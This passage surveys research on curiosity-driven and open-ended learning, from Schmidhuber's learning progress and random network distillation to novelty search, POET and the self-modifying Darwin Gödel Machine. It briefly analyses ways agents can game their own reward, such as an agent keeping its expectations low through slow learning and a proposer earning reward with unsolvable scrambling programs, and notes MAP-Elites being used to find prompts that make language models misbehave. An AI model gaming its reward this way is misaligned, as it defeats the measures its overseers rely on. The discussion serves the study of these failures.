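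Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness. A model could learn a great deal that never helps with the task someone cares about. Epiplexity can also fall when a learner makes a discovery. In one experiment, models predicted patterns generated by applying a simple rule repeatedly. With modest computing power, they learned more and more shapes and collisions, and epiplexity rose. Past a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had found the rule, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, but the same thing happened in astronomy, where one short law replaced a great many separate facts about orbits.

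## Can a learner produce its own training signal?

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner could extract from data already collected. A child or a robot also has to choose what to observe. Sutton wanted to reward an agent for gains in understanding, which requires a number the agent can compute from its own state, such as how surprised it was. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation or intrinsic reward, as opposed to extrinsic reward from the environment, such as the score in a game.

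Most proposals start from surprise. If the learner's model assigned probability p to an observation, the observation's surprise is S = −log₂ p, which is also the number of bits needed to encode it.

### The dark room

The simplest idea is to reward low surprise:

r = −S

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can earn the reward by learning to predict the world well. If it can move, it can earn the reward more easily by finding a dark, silent room and staying there, since nothing in the room will surprise it.

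Critics raise this "dark room" problem against the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed it as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* notes that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection, concluding that "there's more to life than that".

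The theory's defenders reply that surprise depends on the model. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an animal minimises H[S|m], its average surprise given a model m, and evolution has built some expectations into m. Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to being well fed and 0.01 to starving. Starving then produces 6.6 bits of surprise each time the animal checks, however predictable the room is, so it goes out to eat.

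This solves the problem, but the built-in expectations now act as preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls them preferences, and notes that a bat might expect to spend a long time in a dark room, although a human wouldn't. Anyone building a robot this way would have to specify its expectations, and giving an event a low probability would amount to giving it a low reward.

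### The noisy television

The opposite idea is to reward high surprise:

r = S

An agent rewarded for prediction error leaves the dark room and seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built such a system in 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he explains that the design relied on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. The assumption fails for a television showing white noise. The agent can't learn to predict the next frame however long it watches, so it can sit in front of the screen for ever.

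### Learning progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. If S_before is the surprise of an observation under the old model, and S_after is its surprise under the model as updated by learning, the reward is

r = S_before − S_after

For example, suppose an agent can look at three grids of eight black or white squares. One is a blank wall it already knows. Another is a screen that sets every square at random, so each pattern always takes 8 bits to encode. The third follows a rule that the agent has partly worked out, so a pattern takes 6 bits to encode before a little study and 4 bits after it.

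| | Surprise before | Surprise after | Reward for low surprise | Reward for high surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy screen | 8 | 8 | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Learnable puzzle | 6 | 4 | −6 | 6 | 2 |

The rewards for low and high surprise use the surprise before study. An agent rewarded for low surprise picks the wall, and one rewarded for high surprise picks the screen. Only an agent rewarded for progress picks the puzzle, and once it has solved the puzzle, that reward drops to 0 and it moves on.

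Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of compression. An observation is interesting while the learner is still finding ways to describe it in fewer bits, and a discovery such as Newton's law of gravity shortens the description by an unusually large amount. He thinks this also explains why people tire of a song they have just heard ten times, and why they may dislike one whose structure they can't follow.

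The AI researchers Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed a version in which the agent compares its average error in some kind of situation a while ago with its average error there now:

r = (earlier average error) − (recent average error)

Testing on fresh observations helps distinguish progress from memorisation. A learner with a large memory could memorise one frame of white noise and appear to have made progress on it, but memorising it would not help with the next frame.

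Learning progress is still a weak signal for puzzles that give no sign of progress until late. Like the safe with the ten-digit code, they look the same as noise to a beginner. Schmidhuber says his agent would get bored with anything that seems likely to remain incompressible "given the experience so far". He also says that he found the geometric rules behind two of his own drawings only after hundreds of frustrating failures. An agent judging by its progress might well have given up before then.

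Empowerment instead rewards control. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next, written max I(A; S′), where A is the action, S′ is the resulting situation and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. An agent with four buttons that each reliably open the door to a different room has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the buttons do nothing, it has 0. White noise offers no empowerment because the agent can't influence it, and neither does the dark room if there is nothing to do there. But because empowerment rewards having options, an agent that has found a powerful position gains nothing by learning about things it can't affect.

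### Curiosity about what the agent can affect

Learning progress was hard to use with camera images, and Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that there was no known practical way to measure it. They went back to rewarding prediction error but tried to remove the irrelevant part, such as errors in predicting how leaves move in a breeze. LeCun wants his predictors to leave out the same kind of detail.

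Their method uses two networks. An inverse model looks at the situations before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. To do this, it learns a summary φ of each situation, and has no reason to include leaves in φ because leaves reveal nothing about the action. A forward model then predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. The reward is the size of its mistake:

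r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(next situation) − φ(next situation)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction and η is a constant that sets the scale.

The researchers tested this in a nine-room maze built from the video game Doom, where the only reward was 1 point for finding a vest. When the agents started about 270 steps from the vest, a standard reinforcement learner never learned to find it, while the curious version learned to find it in every training run. The curious version still did so when white noise covered 40% of its view, but an agent curious about raw pixels did much worse with the noise. When the agents started 350 steps away, the curious version succeeded in two-thirds of the training runs and the other two agents in none.

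Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying prevented it from seeing anything new. Then it reached a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It never got across, so it had no experience indicating that there was more to see on the other side.

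Curiosity failed in another way on the third level. The agent trained on level one covered an average distance of 319 on level three without further training, but only 98 after more training on curiosity. It was stuck at a hard spot and had already seen everything leading up to that spot, so its reward shrank to almost nothing and its skills decayed. The researchers compare this to boredom.

### Scores that rose without a reward

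A year later, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game scores only for evaluation. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

Most of the scores went up anyway. The curious agents beat random play in 75% of the Atari games with summaries learned by Pathak's method, and in 70% with summaries from an untrained random network. Random play is a low bar, but some of the results were much better. One Mario agent discovered 11 levels. When two curious players shared a game of Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

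In the game Breakout, the same actions raise both the score and the agent's surprise. The player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks and scores a point for each brick hit. Every hit also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which is easier to predict because the agent has seen it many times.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches score because designers arrange their games so that curious people make progress. Players see new scenery when they succeed and return to a familiar beginning when they fail. Outside games, failure often produces something new. A robot that drops a plate sees a new pattern of fragments, and no reset returns it to a familiar scene. Even in Atari the match wasn't universal, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones.

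The same study put a television in a maze and gave the agent a button that changed the channel at random. Agents with curiosity and a reward at the goal usually learned to reach it every time when there was no television. Adding the television made them learn far more slowly, though some eventually succeeded. Pathak's summaries didn't filter out the noise because the agent now controlled it. A change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the button, so including the picture in φ helps the inverse model identify the action, but the forward model can't predict which picture will come next. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also describes this weakness.

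### Montezuma's Revenge

Later in 2018, much the same team ran into the noisy-television problem without having added a television. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores an underground maze, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The researchers had set the game to repeat the player's last action at random now and then, so that an agent couldn't memorise a sequence of moves. An agent that sought prediction errors learned to go back and forth at the border between two rooms, because it could never be sure whether the next step would take it across.

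Their remedy, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe, was to ask a question whose answer isn't random. They start with a network f whose parameters are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output for every screen x that the agent sees, and the reward is the copying error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f means nothing in itself. But f̂ copies it well for screens like those it has trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the error works as a measure of novelty. With this reward alone, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Adding the game's own reward gave these average scores:

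| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| With prediction-error curiosity | 400 | 33 | 0 |
| With random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

The result on Montezuma's Revenge was the first above the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The other two columns show how far this was from a general solution. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, finishing the level requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer ones, and Burda and colleagues found that their agent did this only rarely, by accident. Once the agent had collected the points it had learned to get, it would also jump back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

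Random network distillation doesn't fully solve the noisy-television problem either. Although f has a fixed output for each picture, every frame of white noise is a new picture. In a test with a noisy television, *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that the agent kept receiving some reward for watching and did no better than an agent without curiosity.

### Agents that choose their own goals

So far the agent has had a fixed formula for what is interesting. In *Subjective functions*, Samuel Gershman (2025) proposes an agent that chooses its own goals. It picks a situation to reach, receives a reward of 1 on reaching it, and later picks another. It chooses between goals using a "subjective function", which depends on what the agent already expects.

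His candidate is expected prediction error. Let V̂ be the agent's estimate of the value of a situation, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error at step t is

δ_t = R(s_t) + γV̂(s_(t+1)) − V̂(s_t)

It is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. The subjective function adds up the errors that the agent can expect while pursuing the goal:

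U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Nearly all the estimates in this sum cancel. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁), and the second, multiplied by γ, contains −γV̂(s₁). The same happens at every later step, leaving R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … − V̂(s₀). The expected total of the rewards is the true value V, so

U = V − V̂

This assumes that V̂ stays fixed while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is one step away and ends the task, so its true value is 0.9. If the agent's estimate is 0.5, U should be 0.4. To check this, suppose the agent values the goal situation itself at 0.6. The errors are 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 on the way and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on arrival. Discounting the second error gives a total of 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.4. Once the agent has learned the true value, U is 0 and the agent looks for another goal. U is also 0 for an impossible goal that the agent correctly values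 at 0, so, like learning progress, it gives the agent no reason to pursue mastered or impossible goals.

But the agent has no access to V. If it did, it would already have corrected its estimate of the goal's value to 0.9. So it needs a separate forecast of its own errors, much as Schmidhuber's 1991 system used one network to predict how another would change.

Gershman lists five requirements for a good subjective function. It should lead the agent to cover many goals without cycling through the same ones, and to move quickly to the next goal it can achieve. It should need little extra machinery. It should be hard for the agent to cheat by deceiving itself, and it should not depend much on how the designer describes situations, such as whether the description includes hunger.

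U is good at getting a learner to move on, because it rewards neither finished goals nor hopeless ones. Apart from the extra forecast, it uses prediction errors that many reinforcement learners already compute. Its coverage is less certain, because if a network overwrites old knowledge, the problem Oak Lab is working on, its prediction errors on old goals would rise again and it could cycle among a few of them indefinitely.

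Self-deception is the hardest test. An agent that declared every situation wonderful would soon come to expect this, and U would fall to 0, so that trick fails. But it could also keep its expectations low by learning slowly. Gershman answers that slow learning reduces the real value the agent obtains, which matters in a combined version of his formula:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

With α = 0.2, an honest agent with V = V̂ = 0.9 scores 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18. An agent that holds V̂ at 0.5 scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The honest agent would score higher only if slow learning cut the other agent's real value from 0.9 to below 0.58, a loss of more than a third. The protection against self-deception therefore depends on the task and on α, unless the designer prevents the agent from altering how it learns. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, and so in how easily they deceive themselves.

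He claims the last property, robustness to how the designer describes situations, but gives no argument for it. Some of this robustness may come from using signed errors. If food is worth 1 on hungry days and 0 on full ones, an agent that can't sense hunger will expect 0.5, and its errors of +0.5 and −0.5 will average to zero, but it still can't tell which days are good for seeking food.

The best evidence for the proposal comes from people. In one experiment, children aged four and five had to get pencils from a wall. Most took one within easy reach when an adult told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump for the high ones when the adult invited them to play. Other studies found that people prefer tasks on which they are improving. These results fit a preference for goals with something left to learn, though they don't show that Gershman's formula is the right one. He says the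 framework is not yet a practical algorithm, so nobody knows how well it would work with a very large choice of goals.

### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. One model both invents programming exercises and tries to solve them. In each exercise, the model has to work out a program's output for a given input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

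The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer. To score a proposed exercise, the system lets the solver attempt it several times and finds the share of successes, p. The proposer's reward is

r = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise

If the solver attempts each exercise eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.125 for an exercise solved seven times, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0.875 for one solved once. The proposer gets nothing for an exercise that the solver never gets right, because it may be impossible. The reward is therefore highest for exercises that the solver can solve, but rarely does.

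This reward is a simple stand-in for learning progress, since it measures difficulty without checking whether the model learned anything. A program that scrambled its input beyond recognition and returned a number from 0 to 7 would earn a high reward, because blind guesses would be right about one time in eight. Such a program would be the code equivalent of a noisy television. The system runs each program twice and rejects any that gives different outputs, which removes real randomness but not deterministic scrambling.

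A model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on a lot of code, improved its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had practised only on its own coding exercises. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems that people had collected. For another base model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, self-made exercises gave a smaller gain than problems chosen by people, 3.2 points against 4.5.

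"Zero" refers to the exercises. The system started from one trivial program that returns its input, but the model had already learned to program from a huge amount of human writing. Zhao and colleagues used Python to run every program and determine the right answer, so the model never judged its own answers. This outside check keeps the two roles from drifting into nonsense together, but it is available only where a machine can verify the answer.

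It is less clear how much the model learned that was new to it. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reruns the method on two small models to examine whether self-play takes them beyond what the original models could already do. It also examines whether easier exercises would work better, which is sensible to try because the formula gives the highest reward for exercises the solver almost always fails.

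### The objective moves up a level

None of these learners works without an objective. Each has a formula that turns its own state into a number, and training raises that number. Gershman acknowledges this, calling a subjective function "a higher-order objective function". But nobody has to list the tasks in advance. This answers the part of meanderingmoose's argument about narrow goals, because a curious paperclip maker would have a reason to look at dogs.

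Some systems also learn the formula itself, as a loss function, but Gershman notes that their designers usually tie it to performance on an outside task, since otherwise the system could give every output the highest possible reward. In animals, natural selection provides the outside check, because an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would soon die.

Schmidhuber gives a practical reason for building curiosity into a learner. With unlimited computing power and an ordinary reward, a learner would discover when curiosity is useful, but one with limited computing power and rare rewards might never do so. This supports Sutton's decision to add a reward for understanding, even if pursuing a reward such as nuts would be enough in principle. Schmidhuber's argument depends on the assumption that knowing more about the past helps with later tasks, and he admits that he is ignoring the possibility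 that curiosity could harm the learner.

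## Does searching without a fixed objective discover more?

Curiosity can keep a learner going until a distant reward arrives. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who worked together at the University of Central Florida, go further in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned: The Myth of the Objective*. They argue that when a goal is distant enough, rewarding progress towards it can stop a search from reaching it.

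The argument for searching without a fixed objective is about stepping stones, the intermediate discoveries that make a later one possible. An objective usually measures closeness to the goal, but the stepping stones to a distant goal may look nothing like it. In a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end, pulling the fingers apart seems like the way to free them but only tightens the tube. To get free, you first have to push them together. Researchers call an objective deceptive when its intermediate scores lead the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, add that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its scores are as guidance.

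### A maze with tempting dead ends

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on a simulated robot that has to cross a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network steers the robot, using sensors for the nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. The obvious score is

f = b − d

where d is the robot's final distance from the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. In the hard version of the maze, dead ends run close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. Suppose b is 300. A robot that gets stuck in a dead end 20 units from the goal scores 280, and one that is halfway along the real route but 150 units from the goal scores 150. A search that favours high scores will breed from the stuck robot.

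The networks learn by evolution instead of gradient descent. The program tests 250 networks and makes slightly altered copies of those with the highest scores. The method, called NEAT, starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection.

Novelty search keeps all of this and changes only the score. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far, μ₁ to μₖ:

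ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the point where it ends up, and dist is the squared distance between two such points. Suppose k is 3 and earlier robots stopped at (10, 11), (11, 10) and (12, 10). A new robot that stops at (10, 10) has squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, so its novelty is their average, 2. One that stops at (30, 10) has a novelty of 362 and is far more likely to reproduce.

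The program compares each robot with the current population and with an archive of past behaviours. If the robot's novelty score, ρ, is above a threshold, its behaviour joins the archive, so later robots gain little by returning to the same place. The most novel networks then produce the next generation. The program uses the goal's position only to check whether a robot has arrived and the search can stop.

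| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by rewarding closeness | Runs solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting by closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting by random numbers. A later passage of the paper gives 4 successes for selecting by closeness instead of 3. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used an even more deceptive maze, in which objective-driven search failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48.

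Lehman and Stanley also found an advantage for novelty search outside mazes, when they evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, rewarding distance produced an average of 2.88 metres and novelty search produced 4.04 metres. The best walker covered 6.8 metres when distance was rewarded and 13.7 metres with novelty search. Early on, every robot falls over, and the ones that fall farthest forward score best on distance even if their movements could never become a walk. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but these soon run out, and after that a robot has to stay up for longer to do anything new.

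### What counts as new?

Somebody still has to decide which differences between robots matter. Lehman and Stanley described robots by their final position in a task that required reaching a goal in a maze, so a critic can say that the choice of behaviour space is a hidden objective. They tested how much the results depended on this choice. Recording each robot's position at 200 moments, which gave 400 numbers per robot, did no significant harm. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid of 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still solved the maze reliably. Describing robots by their distance from the goal was much worse, with 11 successes in 40 runs, because robots at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal then counted as alike.

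These tests only partly answer the objection. Novelty search works with more or less detail about position, but all the successful versions used position. The designers therefore had to know that position mattered, though they didn't have to know the route. If they had described robots by how often they turned left, there would have been little reason to expect the robots to cross the maze.

The maze without its outer walls shows another weakness of rewarding novelty. A robot could leave through the gap and keep earning rewards forever by stopping at different points in the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better in that maze, so this failure is no reason to return to that method. But the problem matters a great deal for general intelligence, because most large search spaces contain far more useless possibilities than useful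 ones. A program that writes text, for example, could produce new strings of gibberish indefinitely.

One remedy is to set a minimal criterion that every candidate must meet, then select the most novel of those that pass. Lehman and Stanley suggest that natural evolution works somewhat like this. Organisms have to reproduce, but they can live in very different ways, and nothing specifies what they should become.

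Evolution is a good example of search without a target, but it selects strongly, so it is a poor example of search without selection. Lehman and Stanley reply that strong selection can prevent an innovation by removing the harmful intermediate steps that lead to it. They cite biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that selection explains the growth of complexity, though they acknowledge that this view is controversial. They also point out that an organism with a new way of living can escape competition. That is true, but most organisms do compete for food and mates, so how well they reproduce matters as well as whether they do.

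Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with the objective gave more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is generally better. In Go, the result of a game is a good guide to improvement, and a player can lose in countless new ways, so rewarding novelty seems unlikely to produce a program that beats AlphaGo Zero. The case for novelty search is strongest for problems where no known score leads towards a solution.

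### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that let people breed pictures, is a less artificial example. Each picture was generated by a small neural network that took the position of a pixel and gave its colour. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site used a version of NEAT to produce altered offspring. Users could also continue from pictures that other people had bred.

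Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, report in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that users found thousands of interesting pictures, among them a skull and a butterfly. Most of these pictures had ancestors that did not resemble them. The skull's family tree began with shapeless patterns. Left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, followed by a rough face, both well before anything that looked like a skull. Users could also change direction at any time, for instance when they noticed that an egg's offspring looked like a teapot.

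These lineages are good evidence that a search without a target can find remarkable things. They are weaker evidence that it will find any particular thing, because people traced them backwards from the successes. Nobody set out to make a picture of a skull, and someone who needed one could not have counted on Picbreeder to produce it. The search also depended on the preferences of human judges, who had no fixed objective but recognise faces easily and tend to like symmetry.

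### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues used Picbreeder to ask whether the route to a solution affects what a network can do next. They rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network of the same design, started it from random parameters, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. It learned to draw almost the same skull.

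The networks were very different inside. Their only input is a position in the picture, so each neuron's activity across all positions can be drawn as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons formed a disorderly patchwork, and the skull became symmetrical only at the output.

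The researchers also changed one parameter at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one parameter opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any parameter distorted the picture meaninglessly. The researchers chose which examples to print, but they published the complete set. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, and when they changed random combinations of parameters.

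They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent of it. They hypothesise that training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce such representations, which make it harder for the network to generalise, create and keep learning.

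This is a problem for judging understanding by output, because the two networks produce the same output for every input they could receive. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the gap in terms of intervention. Two representations can match in everything an observer sees but differ on what happens when someone changes part of the system.

It is less clear that the objective caused the difference. Picbreeder's networks also started small and grew, and its users discovered simple regularities first. Woolley and Stanley published an experiment in 2011 that helps separate these causes. They used NEAT with Picbreeder images as explicit targets and no human users, and the resulting networks were considerably more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target or the absence of people caused the difference, rather than gradient descent. But training on a single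 skull also doesn't require a network to learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but leave that experiment for later.

### Are large models fractured too?

The evidence from large models is only suggestive. GPT-3 answered correctly in all three trials when asked how many things there are in a collection of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it was wrong every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. Its image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues take these failures as signs that the models have separate procedures for what should be one skill.

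Other explanations are possible. Replacing words at fixed positions often produces an ungrammatical sentence, which language models strongly tend to avoid, whereas a list of numbers has no grammar to break. The tests are also tiny, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues answer that better coverage can hide a fracture without repairing it, as the perfect skull shows. That is possible, but then a model's correct answers can't count against the hypothesis.

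Evidence from inside the models is therefore more valuable. The Othello networks track the board partly through many narrow rules, such as one for a move to a particular square when two particular neighbours are occupied. Anthropic's researchers found that the language model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. These findings support the claim that trained networks often use patchwork methods. They don't show that open-ended search would do better in large models, since Kumar and colleagues know of no established way to combine it with gradient descent there. Kumar and colleagues suggest drawing inspiration from MAP-Elites and POET, two methods that keep some form of local score.

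### Keeping the best of each kind

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in 2015. Instead of looking for one best solution, it tries to find the best solution of every kind. For a walking robot, it works as follows:

1. The designers choose some features, such as height and weight, and divide their possible values into a grid of cells. They also choose a score, such as speed.
2. The program generates some random robots, tests them and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
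3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the robot there.
4. It measures the copy's height, weight and speed.
5. If the matching cell is empty, the copy moves in. If the cell is occupied, the faster robot stays. The program then returns to step 3.

A tall robot that moves at half a metre per second can therefore survive alongside a short one that moves at three, because they occupy different cells and never compete. If a descendant of the tall robot turns out short and faster than the current short robot, it can take over that robot's cell. This adds the fine-tuning that novelty search lacked, but the designers still have to choose the features and the score.

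Sometimes variety is itself the goal. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used a similar grid to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, repeatedly altered stored situations, and kept those in which TiZero did worst compared with a reference player. The resulting map of weaknesses, which included mistakes over the offside rule, is more useful to a developer than the single worst case. Samvelyan also used the approach to find prompts that make language models misbehave, and Meta used it to make its Llama 3 models safer.

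MAP-Elites keeps the same task throughout. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley presented in 2019, creates tasks and learners together. Its tasks are obstacle courses with stumps, gaps and rough ground, and each course has its own two-legged walker. POET alters existing courses to make new ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, favouring the most novel. It trains each walker on its own course, periodically tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

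These transfers can produce stepping stones that nobody would have planned. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on its knee. Its descendant moved to a course with stumps and had to stand up to get over them. After POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course, the walker beat the kneeling one and kept improving. More training on flat ground alone had not taught the original walker to stand.

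Wang and colleagues then tested whether the detours were necessary. They took difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimiser. The new walkers failed, typically by stopping in front of an obstacle they had not learned to pass. Walkers trained on a series of courses that grew steadily harder towards the target also failed on the hardest courses. This is better evidence for stepping stones than Picbreeder's family trees, because the researchers also tested the direct route.

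The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the test courses were ones it had already solved. If somebody had specified a difficult course in advance, POET might never have produced it or anything similar. Its walkers also learned by optimising a score on each course, so POET is evidence for changing the objective as a learner develops, rather than for doing without one.

### A language model with taste

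An endless supply of new and solvable tasks can still be dull. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that novelty search could keep producing robots that stop at slightly different points in the maze, and that a human observer would find this "underwhelming". Learning progress has the same problem, since an agent that can fetch two logs can make progress by learning to fetch three, then four, and so on.

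OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model to filter out such tasks. The language model receives a list of what the agent can already do and selects other tasks that would be interestingly different. The agent then practises the selected tasks on which it is also making progress. A model trained on a lot of text about what people do with wood might rank building a table above fetching a fifth log. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses language models to write new environments in code.

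In effect, the language model replaces Picbreeder's users. It is cheaper and can run continuously, but its judgments of what is interesting come from what people have already written. This is in tension with Stanley and Lehman's argument that people usually can't recognise the stepping stones to a distant discovery in advance. A model of human interests might correctly reject the fifth log but also reject an odd-looking idea that would have mattered later. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to another limit, which is that agents in such systems do not rewrite the mechanisms by which they improve.

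### An archive of programmers

The Darwin Gödel Machine does rewrite part of that machinery. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

The system starts with one coding agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent studies its own failures on a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, but the language model never changes. The new version then attempts the benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

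Every agent has some chance of becoming the next parent, and that chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. To simplify, suppose the chance were proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has seven children would have a weight of 0.05. One that solves 20% and has no children would have a weight of 0.2, so the system would be four times as likely to pick the second agent.

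After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better tools, such as a way to edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Some of these gains carried over to a different benchmark and a newer language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, and with the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%.

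Picking the best of many agents tends to exaggerate the gain. In the Polyglot run, the winning agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full set. The improvement is still too large to be luck.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that had no archive and always modified its latest agent. It did worse because one bad change made every later improvement harder. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the winning agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. Stanley and Lehman would predict this pattern, but it is weak evidence by itself and less convincing than the comparison with the version that had no archive. Most agents took a test of only 60 tasks, on which chance can easily move a score by six percentage points, so a small dip need not mean that the agent was worse.

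The Darwin Gödel Machine still depends heavily on an objective. Its benchmark score influences every choice of parent, and people fixed the benchmark, the archive and the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues say that a truly open-ended process would let the tasks evolve too. They show that a search can do better on a fixed objective if it doesn't require improvement at every step.

Later versions have changed how the system rates and improves agents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants do instead of by its own score. This is a direct attempt to measure whether an agent is a good stepping stone, though the system can only estimate that from the descendants it has already produced. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses what it calls comparative evolution.

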